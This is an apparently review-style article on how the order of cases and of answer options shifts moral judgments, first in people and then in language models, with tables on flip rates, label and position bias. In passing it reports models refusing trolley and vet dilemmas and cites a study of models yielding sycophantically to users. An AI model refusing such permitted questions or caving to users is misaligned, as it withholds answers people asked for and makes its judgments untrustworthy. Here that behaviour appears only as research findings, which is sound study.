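Wiegmann and colleagues propose that people transfer a judgment from one case to the next. For example, someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death notices that flipping the switch also kills one person to save five, and judges it more harshly than they otherwise would. In their account, this is most likely when the first verdict is strongly negative, the second case would normally get a positive one, and the two seem morally similar. They tested this with a series of five trolley cases, three of which were intermediate between pushing and switching. The results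 largely confirmed the predicted pattern.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people. In a study of several kinds of moral scenario, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. They followed it with a larger experiment. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated a switch case and one other case, in which the agent either pushed a person into the path of a runaway boxcar or dropped them there with a lever. The scale ran from 1, "extremely morally good", to 7, "extremely morally bad":

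| Case | Average rating when judged first | Average rating when judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Ratings of the switch case shifted the most, as in the earlier studies, but with this many participants, smaller shifts in the other two cases were also statistically significant. Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between pushing and switching. When the switch case came first, 24% gave the two the same rating, compared with 45% when pushing came first.

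Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no significant difference between philosophers and other academics in the size of these effects. They also asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the trolley problem or said they already had a stable opinion about it, though these results are less certain because the subgroups were small.

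In the 2012 study, the order of the cases affected how many philosophers went on to endorse the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Endorsement was 62% in one order and 46% in the other. This effect did not replicate in the larger experiment, where endorsement was 59% and 62%, a difference well within chance.

Scenario order doesn't always have an effect, either. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, participants judged the trolley and footbridge cases with an unrelated, non-moral item in between, and a preliminary analysis showed no order effect. The interruption may have weakened the link between the two cases, though one null result isn't enough to establish that. The Moral Machine also placed a short animated distraction between scenarios, and Awad and colleagues found much the same preferences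 throughout a session of 13 scenarios.

The idea of transfer may also be too simple. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, gave pairs of life-or-death legal cases to 1,023 people across five studies. In one pair, a hospital patient with either multiple sclerosis or long-term depression wanted to end his life there and donate his organs. When judging the first version they saw, 62% of people would have allowed it for multiple sclerosis and 21% for depression. Across the studies, order changed the verdict on one case in a pair and left the other stable, much as in the trolley experiments. But some verdicts moved away from the verdict on the earlier case, which a simple wish to be consistent can't explain.

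Alternatively, the first case may draw attention to a consideration that people would otherwise overlook in the second, which could move their verdict in either direction. However, when Troop and Lagnado tried to draw attention to the relevant information in other ways, they did not get the same effect. It is still unclear exactly what people carry over from one case to the next.

### Why scenario order can't stand in for option order

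A scenario-order effect requires an earlier case and depends on what that case was about. People judge the switch case more harshly after the footbridge case, but an unrelated question might have no effect. With a position effect, people favor a place in the list regardless of which option is there. People also give each scenario its own verdict, so one verdict can change while the other stays the same. That can't happen with two answers to the same question, because choosing one means not choosing the other.

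The 16-point drop in the study by Lanteri and colleagues came from changing the order of the *cases*, so it is not a human benchmark for option order. The experiment did not test the effect of swapping "acceptable" and "unacceptable". The boxcar experiment does not provide a benchmark either, because its rating scale always started at "extremely morally good". Any preference for the start of the scale could have affected the ratings in both groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

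Schwitzgebel and Cushman also gave participants a problem with two options. A disease was expected to kill 800 people. Program A would save 200 of them for certain, while Program B had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. Some participants read the same options described by how many would die. Among philosophers who saw the problem first, 32% chose the gamble when the options described people saved and 79% when they described deaths. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the problems, but the certain option was always Program A and the gamble Program B. The 47-point difference is therefore due to the wording, and the experiment can't show how many people would have chosen the gamble if it had been Program A.

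## How far does option order move language models' moral choices?

Swapping the order of the options can reverse anywhere from none to nearly all of a language model's moral verdicts. The largest effects are mostly in older or smaller models that had to answer in a single word. Several current models shift by only a few points on average when they judge whether an action was wrong, but some still change many of their answers when neither option is clearly better.

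### The first surveys

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave a version of GPT-3.5 psychology surveys about a thousand times each. One question asked for political orientation on a scale from "strongly liberal" to "strongly conservative", and 99.6% of runs chose "strongly conservative". When the researchers reversed the scale, 99.3% chose "strongly liberal". The model chose the last option almost every time, an order shift of about −99 points.

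This answer hardly varied before the reversal, so it could have been mistaken for a firm conviction. Park and colleagues reversed the options for all nine answers that were this uniform, and six of them still appeared in at least 90% of runs. One of the six was the verdict that pushing the man in the footbridge case is impermissible, which appeared in every run before the reversal and in more than 99% after it.

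Reversing the order of the options barely changed the model's answer to one moral question but flipped its answer to a closely related one. Both questions asked about a company chairman whose decision had a side effect, and offered answers on a seven-point scale. When the side effect was harmful, the model assigned "a lot of blame" in 100% of runs with one order and 94% with the other. When it was helpful, the model assigned "a lot of praise" in 99% of runs with one order and "no praise" in 96% with the other. The researchers reversed the options only for questions that had received uniform answers, so they did not test the case of diverting the trolley, which 36% of runs had accepted.

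Scherrer and colleagues accounted for option order in the design of their 2023 survey. They wrote each of their 1,367 dilemmas in three formats: a choice between A and B, an instruction to repeat the chosen action, and a yes-or-no question about whether the model would prefer one action to the other. Each format appeared with the actions in both orders, making six versions of each dilemma. They sampled five or ten replies to each version at temperature 1 and averaged the results.

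But an average of 50% can come from a model that is undecided in all six versions or from one that always chooses whichever action comes first. To distinguish these, the researchers calculated how far the answers to each version diverged from the average over all six, and subtracted the mean divergence from 1 to get a consistency score. The undecided model scores 1 because its answers split evenly in every version. The model that always chooses the first action scores 0 because its answers are unanimous within each version, but the answers to half the versions contradict those to the other half. Shi and Scherrer (2024) point out in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* that such a model would look very certain and very inconsistent.

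Three small OpenAI models nearly fit this description, even on questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. The researchers read the replies and attributed the inconsistency partly to the order of the actions and partly to the format. The score combines the two, so it doesn't measure the order effect separately.

### Self-driving cars

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave several language models computer-generated dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine. Most of the models shared some human preferences, such as saving people over pets. Oh and Demberg repeated the experiment and tested whether its results depended on how the options were presented.

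Each prompt described two possible outcomes of a brake failure, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked for a one-word answer about which was better. In one example, the car could carry on and kill three elderly people who were crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside it. Oh and Demberg then swapped the two outcomes and left the labels in their usual order. In a separate version they swapped the labels and left the outcomes where they were. The table shows how often four open models changed the outcome they chose, using 50,000 dilemmas:

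| Model | Flip rate, outcomes swapped | Flip rate, only labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.7% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.1% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.3% | 36.7% |

A model that guessed would change its answer on 50% of the dilemmas. Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B were close to that when the outcomes swapped places. Mistral's 78% is too high for guessing, so the model must have kept choosing the same slot regardless of which outcome was in it. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for a particular label, but Mistral seems to have followed the place in the list instead. A model that followed a label should have changed most of its answers when only the labels moved, and Mistral changed 10%.

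Some of these flips will be due to chance because the models answered at temperature 0.6. The study didn't measure how often answers changed when the option order stayed the same, so we can't tell how many. Ok and colleagues found that, on general-knowledge questions, two of three commercial models changed their answers about as often when a question was repeated unchanged as when its options were reordered.

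Oh and Demberg also report how often several models chose each case in a counterbalanced dataset, where the difference between the two shares is the order shift:

| Model | Chose Case 1 | Chose Case 2 | Order shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | under 1% | 99.0% | about −98 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 32.8% | 59.4% | −27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.0% | 52.8% | −7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.3% | 48.7% | −2 |

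OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, chose Case 2 in 49,521 of 50,000 dilemmas. A version with further training on human preferences still chose it 96% of the time. GPT-4 had a much larger order shift than the weaker GPT-3.5, so more capable models were not always less affected by order. Llama 3.1 70B had an order shift of only 7 points but a flip rate of 19%.

The effect of order also depended on how the two groups in a dilemma differed. For each attribute, Oh and Demberg selected about a thousand dilemmas in which the groups differed only in that attribute. They counted an answer as stable only if the model chose the same outcome in all three versions of a dilemma: the original, one with the outcomes swapped, and one with the outcomes swapped and labelled "(A)" and "(B)". Random guessing would fail this test 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B failed about as often when the groups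 differed in age (73%), gender (76%) or fitness (78%). It failed much less often when they differed in social status (39%) or number (16%), and in only 4% of choices between people and pets.

They also wrote prompts with a clearly right answer, in which people died in one case and were spared in the other. Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly 99.7% of the time in each order, so order changed its answer on at most about 0.6% of these prompts.

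Oh and Demberg conclude that the models could not carry out the moral reasoning these dilemmas require. This seems fair for the smaller models, whose answers were close to guesses or depended on the position of the options. It is too sweeping for Llama 3.1 70B, which consistently saved people over pets and usually saved the larger group. That model had no stable preference between men and women, but this is hardly a failure of moral reasoning.

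### How an unbalanced dataset produced false preferences

Oh and Demberg discovered a second problem by accident. When they labelled the outcomes "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 either gave no valid answer or almost always chose (B). The analysis still found strong preferences, nearly the opposite of those the model had shown with the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2". It should have found none, because in a balanced dataset a model that always takes the second option spares the old as often as the young and men as often as women.

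The cause was the program that generated Takemoto's dilemmas, which had not distributed the outcomes evenly between the two slots. Oh and Demberg counted them and then rewrote the program:

| Outcome that spares | Original: as Case 1 | Original: as Case 2 | Rebalanced: as Case 1 | Rebalanced: as Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 6,256 | 2,086 | 4,098 | 4,263 |
| Pets | 6,278 | 2,039 | 4,115 | 4,176 |
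| The old | 6,385 | 2,071 | 4,176 | 4,186 |
| Higher status | 6,237 | 2,070 | 4,110 | 4,158 |
| The fit | 6,109 | 2,094 | 4,156 | 4,350 |
| Males | 6,249 | 2,126 | 4,152 | 4,060 |

A model that ignores the dilemmas and always answers "Case 2" would spare the young in 6,385 of the original dataset's 8,456 dilemmas about age, or 75.5%, and the old in the other 24.5%. It would therefore appear to favour the young by 51 percentage points, close to the 49 points by which human participants in the Moral Machine favoured them. If it always answered "Case 1" instead, it would appear to favour the old by 51 points. In the rebalanced dataset, either fixed answer produces an apparent age preference of about zero.

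In all 24,831 dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians, passengers were always in the same slot and pedestrians in the other, so no analysis of those answers could have separated a preference for passengers from a preference for their slot.

This distorted Takemoto's results more for models that leaned more strongly towards one slot. For the six attributes in the table, the false preference is about half the size of the lean. In Oh and Demberg's replication, Llama 2 chose Case 1 in 53% of its valid answers and Case 2 in 47%, a lean of 6 points. If each model's lean was the same in every kind of dilemma, Llama 2's would add only about 3 points to the measured preference on each attribute, and GPT-4's lean of 27 points would add about 13.

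The imbalance may also explain why Takemoto found that most of the models, unlike people, preferred to spare the less fit, with Llama 2 as the exception. The option that spared the less fit usually appeared as Case 2, which GPT-4 favoured, while the option that spared the fit usually appeared as Case 1, which Llama 2 favoured. However, GPT-3.5 leaned towards Case 2 by only 2 points, too little to account for its result.

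With the rebalanced dataset, OLMo's apparent preferences were close to zero for most attributes, but it favoured passengers over pedestrians. It rarely chose Case 1 in dilemmas between these two groups, and all 237 times it did, it saved the passengers. The larger models still had some clear preferences, but many differed from those Takemoto had reported.

### Which of two wrongs is worse?

*Do large language models rank moral values?* tested five more recent models between January and April 2026. It used one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of wrongdoing, based on *moral foundations theory*, which divides moral concerns into types such as care, fairness and loyalty. In one description, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats. In another, the US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. The descriptions came from *Moral foundations vignettes*, a collection that Clifford,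 Iyengar and colleagues published in 2015. The researchers paired each kind of wrongdoing with every other kind, which made 21 pairs, and did this for six levels of severity, from the most severe wrongs to the mildest. They gave each model every pair in both orders, labelled "Situation 1" and "Situation 2", and told it to reply with the number of the morally worse one.

The researchers turned off reasoning in all five models and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token. They counted a model as judging one wrong worse than another if it gave that answer a probability of at least one half. They then checked whether the 21 verdicts in a set formed a ranking. Some sets did not because they contained a circle, as when a model might judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

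Reversing the pairs changed the ranking, or changed which verdicts formed a cycle, in 26 of 30 comparisons (five models, six sets each). GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders for three sets. DeepSeek V3.2 had one stable set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick had none.

This test is demanding because a single changed verdict out of 21 is enough to change a ranking, and a verdict can change when a probability moves from 0.51 to 0.49. If each verdict had an independent 9% chance of flipping, about 26 of 30 sets would change.

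The published rankings allow a finer comparison. When a set has a ranking in both orders, the two rankings show exactly which of the 21 verdicts changed. The table counts the changes in those sets:

| Model | Sets with a ranking in both orders | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 4 of 105 (4%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 37 of 42 (88%) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 38 of 42 (90%) |
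| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 20 of 21 (95%) |

When the researchers reversed the order of the options, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek changed few of their verdicts, while the other three models reversed nearly all of theirs. The rankings don't fit the explanation that these three models always answered "1", although that would also reverse their verdicts. Grok's original ranking seems to reflect what the situations were about, because its ranking of the most severe wrongs differs from GPT-5.2's in only one pair, and GPT-5.2's hardly changed when the order was reversed. If Grok had always chosen the first situation, its original ranking would reflect only how the researchers had arranged the pairs.

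Grok's reversed ranking is almost an exact mirror image of its original one. It puts the ambassador's joke at the top and a man who stops his wife from leaving home at the bottom, with a probability of at least 90% for every pair. Either Grok began to pick the *less* serious wrong when the order changed, which would be very strange, or the analysis matched its reversed answers to the wrong situations. The same uncertainty applies to Gemini and Llama 4. The researchers have released the probabilities, so this should be easy to check. Until someone does, the figures for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek are the safer guide to the size of the effect.

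Reasoning might reduce the effect of option order further. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking models to think step by step consistently reduced their bias toward particular positions, and that DeepSeek V3.2 showed almost no such bias with its thinking mode on. Those tests did not use moral questions. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) did, and found that thinking changed the majority verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model. These may have been mostly the close cases in which order matters, but the comparison doesn't show that.

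### Verdicts on a single action

Order effects are much smaller in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, which is mainly about whether models give in when users disagree with them. Its 240 moral items are short first-person accounts, such as one about pouring water on an open wound to clean it. The model judges whether the action was "morally wrong" or "morally acceptable", and could reason briefly in writing before answering.

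The order shift in its first answers is +2.1 points (95% interval 1.6 to 2.6), so the primacy effect is small but well established. Answers varied in only 17.3% of question-model pairs, so the shift among those pairs must average about 12 points.

When the models then had to give their verdict again in a follow-up message, GPT-5 mini stood out. It favoured the first-listed verdict by 15.8 points when it could reply freely, but it favoured the last-listed one by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no and by 12.9 points when it had lettered options. The direction of its order effect therefore depended on the answer format. GPT-6 Astra, which always reasons before it answers, showed no order effect in these checks.

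### "Yes or No" and "No or Yes"

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tested order as part of a replication. An earlier study had asked OpenAI models whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem and whether to push the person in the footbridge case, always with the instruction to answer "Yes or No". Himmelreich reversed this to "No or Yes", asking each version 100 times. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answer directly, while o3 and o3-mini reason first:

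| Model | Lever: "Yes" when listed first / last | Footbridge: "Yes" when listed first / last | Footbridge: refusals when "Yes" is first / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% / 14% | 0% / 0% | almost none |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% / 88% | 7% / 0% | almost none |
| o3-mini | 100% / 100% | 2% / 2% | 86% / 52% |
| o3 | 86% / 94% | 5% / 6% | 55% / 28% |

GPT-4o mini showed the clearest shift in "Yes" answers, 12 points in the lever case. The 8-point shift in o3 went in the opposite direction and could easily be due to chance.

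Refusals changed much more. When "No" was listed first in the footbridge case, o3-mini's refusals fell by 34 percentage points and its "No" answers rose from 12% to 46%. For o3, refusals fell by 27 points and "No" answers rose from 40% to 66%. The share of "Yes" answers hardly changed in either model. Recording only how often models endorsed pushing would have shown no order effect, and discarding the refusals would have hidden most of it. The usual rule that order shifts both options equally also fails here, because a refusal is in effect a third option.

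GPT-4o's answers changed more between test dates than between option orders. Himmelreich gave the same version of the model the original lever prompt on two dates nine days apart, and "Yes" fell from 30% to 14%. He suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters. An order effect is therefore convincing only if researchers collect both orders at about the same time, as he did. His experiment also changed only the order in which the prompt mentioned the two answers. Separating the effect of position from a general bias toward the word "yes" requires a design like Huang's, which varies them independently.

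### When no option is clearly better

Current models still show large order effects. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), four models chose which of two attributes a future update should improve, answering with a single letter. Swapping the options changed GPT-5.6-Terra's choice in 18.8% of pairs with a clear winner, and Claude Sonnet 5's in 46.2%. Gemma 4 31B's rate was close to GPT-5.6-Terra's, and Qwen3.8-27B's was close to Claude Sonnet 5's.

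These resemble moral dilemmas in that both options have something to recommend them, though they are not moral verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5 was also one of the models in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, where most of the order effects in the follow-up came from GPT-5 mini. The contrast could be due to the questions, since it is often easy to judge whether something is wrong or acceptable, or to the format, since a model that replies with one letter can't write anything before answering. No study has varied the questions and the format separately in the same model.

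Longer lists of options make a modest position effect look smaller than it is. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas about cultural conflict, each with ten answers that reflected the values of different regions of the world. It rates the overall effect of position as negligible, based on a standard statistic for the whole list. Yet in nine of the ten regional groups, models chose the group's answer disproportionately often when it came first. For the two groups it gives as examples, the first position accounted for about 15.5% of choices, roughly one and a half times the 10% that an even spread would give.

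The table lists the main results. The sizes are comparable only between rows that use the same measure.

| Study | Models | Task | Measure | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Own political orientation | Order shift | about −99 points |
| Park and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Footbridge verdict | Change in verdict after reversal | under 1 point |
| Oh and Demberg | Four open models, 7B to 70B | Whom a self-driving car should spare | Flip rate | 19% to 78% |
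| Oh and Demberg | OLMo | Same | Order shift | about −98 points |
| Oh and Demberg | GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4 | Same | Order shift | −2, −7 and −27 points |
| *Do large language models rank moral values?* | Five models, no reasoning | Which of two wrongs is worse | Sets whose ranking or circular verdicts changed | 26 of 30 (GPT-5.2: 3 of 6) |
| *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* | Ten commercial models | Wrong or acceptable | Order shift | +2.1 points |
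| Himmelreich | Four OpenAI models | Pull the lever? | Order shift for "Yes" | −8 to +12 points |
| Himmelreich | o3, o3-mini | Push the person? | Order shift for "No" | +26 and +34 points |
| *The Assistant's Ideal Self* | GPT-5.6-Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 | Which attribute to improve (not a moral verdict) | Flip rate | 18.8% and 46.2% |
| *CCD-Bench* | 17 models | Ten answers to a cultural dilemma | Share of a group's choices made in first position | about 15.5% in two groups (even spread: 10%) |

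## Is the model drawn to the place in the list, the label or the answer word?

The place in the list, the label and the answer word can all affect a model's moral choices, and models differ in which matters most. In the most detailed study, the models with the largest biases mainly favoured the word "no" and, to a lesser extent, whichever answer came last. Some older models instead favoured a letter such as B wherever it appeared. A model's bias toward a place in the list can also weaken or reverse when the labels change.

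Swapping two options once can't show whether the model is drawn to the place, the label or the answer word, because the swap usually changes an option's place and label together. In *PageRecall* (2026), a test of question answering about research papers, the developers' system chose D for 22 of 50 questions. D was also the last of the four options, so they could not tell whether the system favoured the letter or the place.

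### Three ways to swap two options

The remedy is to move the texts and the labels separately. With two options there are four possible layouts:

| Layout | Top line | Bottom line |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A. File a report | B. Talk to the friend |
| Texts swapped | A. Talk to the friend | B. File a report |
| Labels swapped | B. File a report | A. Talk to the friend |
| Whole lines swapped | B. Talk to the friend | A. File a report |

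Swapping the texts gives each course a new place and a new label. Swapping the labels gives it a new label in the same place, and swapping whole lines gives it a new place with the same label. It follows what a model with a fixed habit would do:

| Swap | Model that always takes the top line | Model that always answers A | Model that chooses by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts only | Changes course | Changes course | Keeps course |
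| Labels only | Keeps course | Changes course | Keeps course |
| Whole lines | Changes course | Keeps course | Keeps course |

Real models are mixtures. Suppose that place alone decides a share *a* of the dilemmas, the label alone decides a share *b*, and content decides the rest. Then:

flip rate, texts only = *a* + *b*

flip rate, labels only = *b*

flip rate, whole lines = *a*

If this simple account is right, the texts-only flip rate should equal the sum of the other two flip rates, which a study can check by running all three swaps.

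The account fails when both pulls act on the same dilemma. Suppose a model has a strong pull toward the letter A and an equally strong pull toward the bottom line. When A is on top, as in the original layout, the pulls cancel and the model chooses by content. They also cancel when only the texts are swapped, so a study that always prints A above B would miss both biases. When B is on top, both pulls favour the bottom line and can outweigh the content.

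### Twelve models, three swaps

In *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (2024), Zhou, Guo and colleagues ran all three swaps on Scherrer and colleagues' dilemmas. They tested 12 models, all now old, on 680 ambiguous dilemmas and 687 with a clearly better answer. For the open models, they compared the probabilities of the two letters, and they ran the two commercial models at temperature 0. Their consistency score is the percentage of dilemmas in which the model chooses the same action after a swap, or 100 minus the flip rate.

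These are some of the scores on the ambiguous dilemmas:

| Model | Texts only | Labels only | Whole lines | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 18.7% | 10.7% | 90.0% | Following the label |
| Llama-2-70b | 20.9% | 11.8% | 90.6% | Following the label |
| Gemma-2b | 31.9% | 88.2% | 39.6% | Following the place |
| Mistral-7B | 61.2% | 50.7% | 86.0% | Content, with some label |
| Gemini-1.0-pro | 85.7% | 88.8% | 88.5% | Content |
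| Average of all 12 | 51.6% | 58.3% | 75.4% | |

Llama-2-13b looks very consistent under one swap and very inconsistent under another, a gap of 79 points. Zhou and colleagues found that it tended to answer B in every layout, which explains the gap. Gemma-2b shows nearly the opposite pattern. Gemma-2b's flip rates fit the simple account well, since 11.8% and 60.4% sum to 72.2%, close to the 68.1% it showed when only the texts moved.

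Some results on the clear dilemmas were stranger. Llama-2-13b scored about 72% when only the texts or only the labels moved, but 32.5% when whole lines moved, the one swap that can't affect a model that follows labels. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 90.8% when only the texts moved and 98.3% when whole lines moved, but 46.6% when only the labels moved.

Opposing pulls could explain both results if the better action was usually option A, on the top line, in the original layout. Suppose Llama-2-13b was drawn to the label B and to the top line. These pulls would cancel in the original layout, leaving the model to pick the better action. Swapping whole lines would put the worse action on top with the label B, so both pulls would favour it. The same would happen to GPT-3.5-turbo when the labels moved if it was drawn to the label A and to the bottom line. If this is right, the scores depend partly on which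 layout counted as the original, and randomising that layout would have made them easier to interpret.

### A correction that makes the bias worse

Zhou and colleagues report average consistency of 60.7% on ambiguous dilemmas and 84.8% on clear ones, after a correction meant to remove both biases. The correction multiplies each of the three scores by a factor and averages the results:

corrected score = average of [score × (1 − α*D*)]

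*D* combines a measure of position bias, *D*pos, with a measure of label bias, *D*label (their term for label bias is "selection bias"):

| Swap | *D* |
|---|---|
| Texts only | *D*pos + *D*label |
| Labels only | *D*label − *D*pos |
| Whole lines | *D*pos − *D*label |

Both measures use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. *D*pos measures how far the labels-only score is from the other two scores, and *D*label does the same for the whole-lines score.

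*D*pos is flawed because it ignores the direction of the difference between scores. It is large when a model tends to take the top line, which makes the labels-only score much higher than the others, but also when a model tends to answer B, which makes the labels-only score much lower than the whole-lines score. This is why Zhou and colleagues find high position bias as well as high label bias in Llama-2-13b, although its scores on the ambiguous dilemmas look like those of a model that mostly follows the label.

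The signs in the published formula also appear to be reversed. Zhou and colleagues explain that position bias raises the labels-only score, so a correction should lower it. Because *D*pos has a minus sign in the labels-only case and the formula subtracts α*D*, the correction raises the score instead. Both biases lower the texts-only score, but the formula lowers it further.

The constant α determines how much the correction affects the results. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.1 by hand rather than deriving it, and also tried values from 0.005 to 0.3. At 0.1 the correction changes little, so the reported figures are close to the plain averages of the three swaps, which are 61.7% and 85.2%.

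A plain average is also a poor measure of moral consistency. A model that ignores the dilemmas and always takes the top line scores 0%, 100% and 0% on the three swaps, which averages 33%. The texts-only score is safer because always choosing the same position or label cannot raise it. On that swap, the 12 models averaged 51.6% on ambiguous dilemmas, about what guessing would produce, and 86.5% on clear ones. The main finding still holds, since models were less consistent on ambiguous dilemmas under every swap, but the gap is larger than the corrected averages suggest.

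### Mistral and Llama 2 again

In the self-driving car dilemmas, Mistral 7B flipped 78.2% of its answers when the outcomes moved and 10.0% when only the labels did. By the swap table, these rates fit a preference for a place in the list better than the label preference that Oh and Demberg proposed. On the simple account, the answer depended on the label in 10% of the dilemmas, on place in about 68%, and on content in the remaining 22%. Swapping whole lines would test this and should flip about 68% of the answers.

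Zhou and colleagues found the opposite for Mistral-7B. In their ambiguous dilemmas, swapping the labels flipped 49% of its choices, while swapping whole lines flipped only 14%. They used the labels A and B and compared the probabilities of the letters, whereas Oh and Demberg used "Case 1" and "Case 2" and classified written replies. The two studies may also have used different versions of the model. Any of these differences could affect the result, so it would be a mistake to say that Mistral follows the place or the label without naming the format.

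Llama 2 7B's results show how a preference for a label and a preference for a place in the list can cancel out. The model chose Case 1 in 53% of its valid answers to the original prompts, which listed Case 1 first, but strongly preferred Case 1 when Oh and Demberg put the label "Case 2" above "Case 1". A preference for the label alone should have been just as visible in the original prompts. An added preference for the last option could explain the difference, because the two preferences would have opposed each other in the original layout and worked together in the new one. The model also tended to choose (B) when the options had letters, which fits a preference for the last option and a preference for the letter B equally well.

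The simple account, in which place, label or content alone decides the answer to each dilemma, does not fit every model. Llama 3.1 70B flipped more often when only the labels moved (36.7%) than when the outcomes did (19.3%), which that account rules out. The model could be responding to more than one of these at once, or it could be confused by the unusual sight of a list that starts with "Case 2".

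### Why would a model prefer a letter?

When a model answers with a letter, it may choose "A" over "B" because it gives the letter "A" itself extra probability, whatever the two options are. Zheng and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2024 after testing 20 models on multiple-choice questions, as Ovcharov (2026) explains in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that "A" might be favoured simply because it is more common in English than "D".

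That can't be the whole explanation, because models prefer different letters. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, give some of the figures from Zheng and colleagues' study. On 1,000 questions whose correct answers were evenly spread over four letters, two models answered as follows:

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 34.6% | 27.3% | 22.3% | 15.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 22.5% | 25.6% | 32.3% | 19.6% |

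The frequency of the word "a" might help to explain LLaMA's preference for A, but it does not explain why GPT-3.5 preferred C.

Zheng and colleagues found evidence against position as the main cause by changing the questions in two ways. Moving the letters to different places made little difference to how unevenly the models performed, but removing them cut the measure of unevenness from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B-Instruct. Falcon kept almost half of its bias without any letters, so something else must also have contributed. This is not a perfectly clean test, because without letters researchers have to compare the options' full texts instead of the probabilities of four letters.

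Zhou and colleagues also removed the letters and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to repeat its preferred action. Without them, its consistency when the texts swapped places rose from 40.9% to 71.6% on ambiguous dilemmas and from 90.8% to 96.9% on clear ones. These scores are close to the 73.2% and 98.3% it reached when whole lines moved and each action kept its letter. This is what one would expect if the letters caused about half of its flips on ambiguous dilemmas, and place or chance differences between near-equal options caused the rest.

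Ovcharov's results favour position as the explanation. The study used 11,990 four-option questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges. Replacing the usual letters with Cyrillic ones or with digits left an aversion to the first option essentially unchanged. If a low probability for the letter "A" had caused the aversion, changing the letter should have weakened it. By contrast, a different model in the study, Llama 3.1 8B, answered A to 92% of questions when given only the options. These are legal questions with correct answers, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in moral dilemmas, but they show that a token preference is not the only cause.

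Letters may even weaken a position effect. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied models that write multiple-choice questions and found that they put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters. Writing questions is a different task from answering them, so this is only weak evidence that removing letters could also strengthen primacy in answers.

These biases could come from training. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that scores their replies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that strong reward models also have a position bias, and argues that they could pass it on to the models they train. Zhou and colleagues also suspect training, because Llama-2-13b and Llama-2-70b had similar biases and the same training data. But Llama-2-7b had that data too, and it showed no sign of the larger models'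 strong preference for a label. On the ambiguous dilemmas, it scored 59.3% when the labels moved and 60.3% when whole lines moved.

Position could matter for reasons unrelated to the letters. These models process text from left to right, so their internal representation of the second option can depend on the first, but not the reverse. The last option is also closest to where the answer begins. Both are plausible causes, but the studies above can't test them because they measure only the models' answers and output probabilities. Finding the cause would require changing the computation inside the network and checking whether the order effect disappears. Huang leaves that to a separate study of open models, which is still under review.

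### Yes, no, first and last

A model that answers "no" to "Do you approve of filing the report? Answer yes or no" may object to filing the report. It may also favour the word "no", favour the answer that comes last, or tend to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang's study was designed to separate these explanations.

Huang's study used 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' comparison of models with people. The dilemmas cover subjects such as assisted suicide, a lifeboat and the killing of a tyrant, and each offers a choice between an option with better consequences and one that follows a moral rule. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning the models could do. Each of the 1.35 million trials was a new conversation at temperature 1. The main results use 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the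 two about a vet.

The basic design crosses two changes. One replaces "approve" with "oppose", and the other replaces "yes or no" with "no or yes". Applied to the shoplifting dilemma, it would separate most of the explanations:

| Respondent | Approve? Yes or no | Approve? No or yes | Oppose? Yes or no | Oppose? No or yes |
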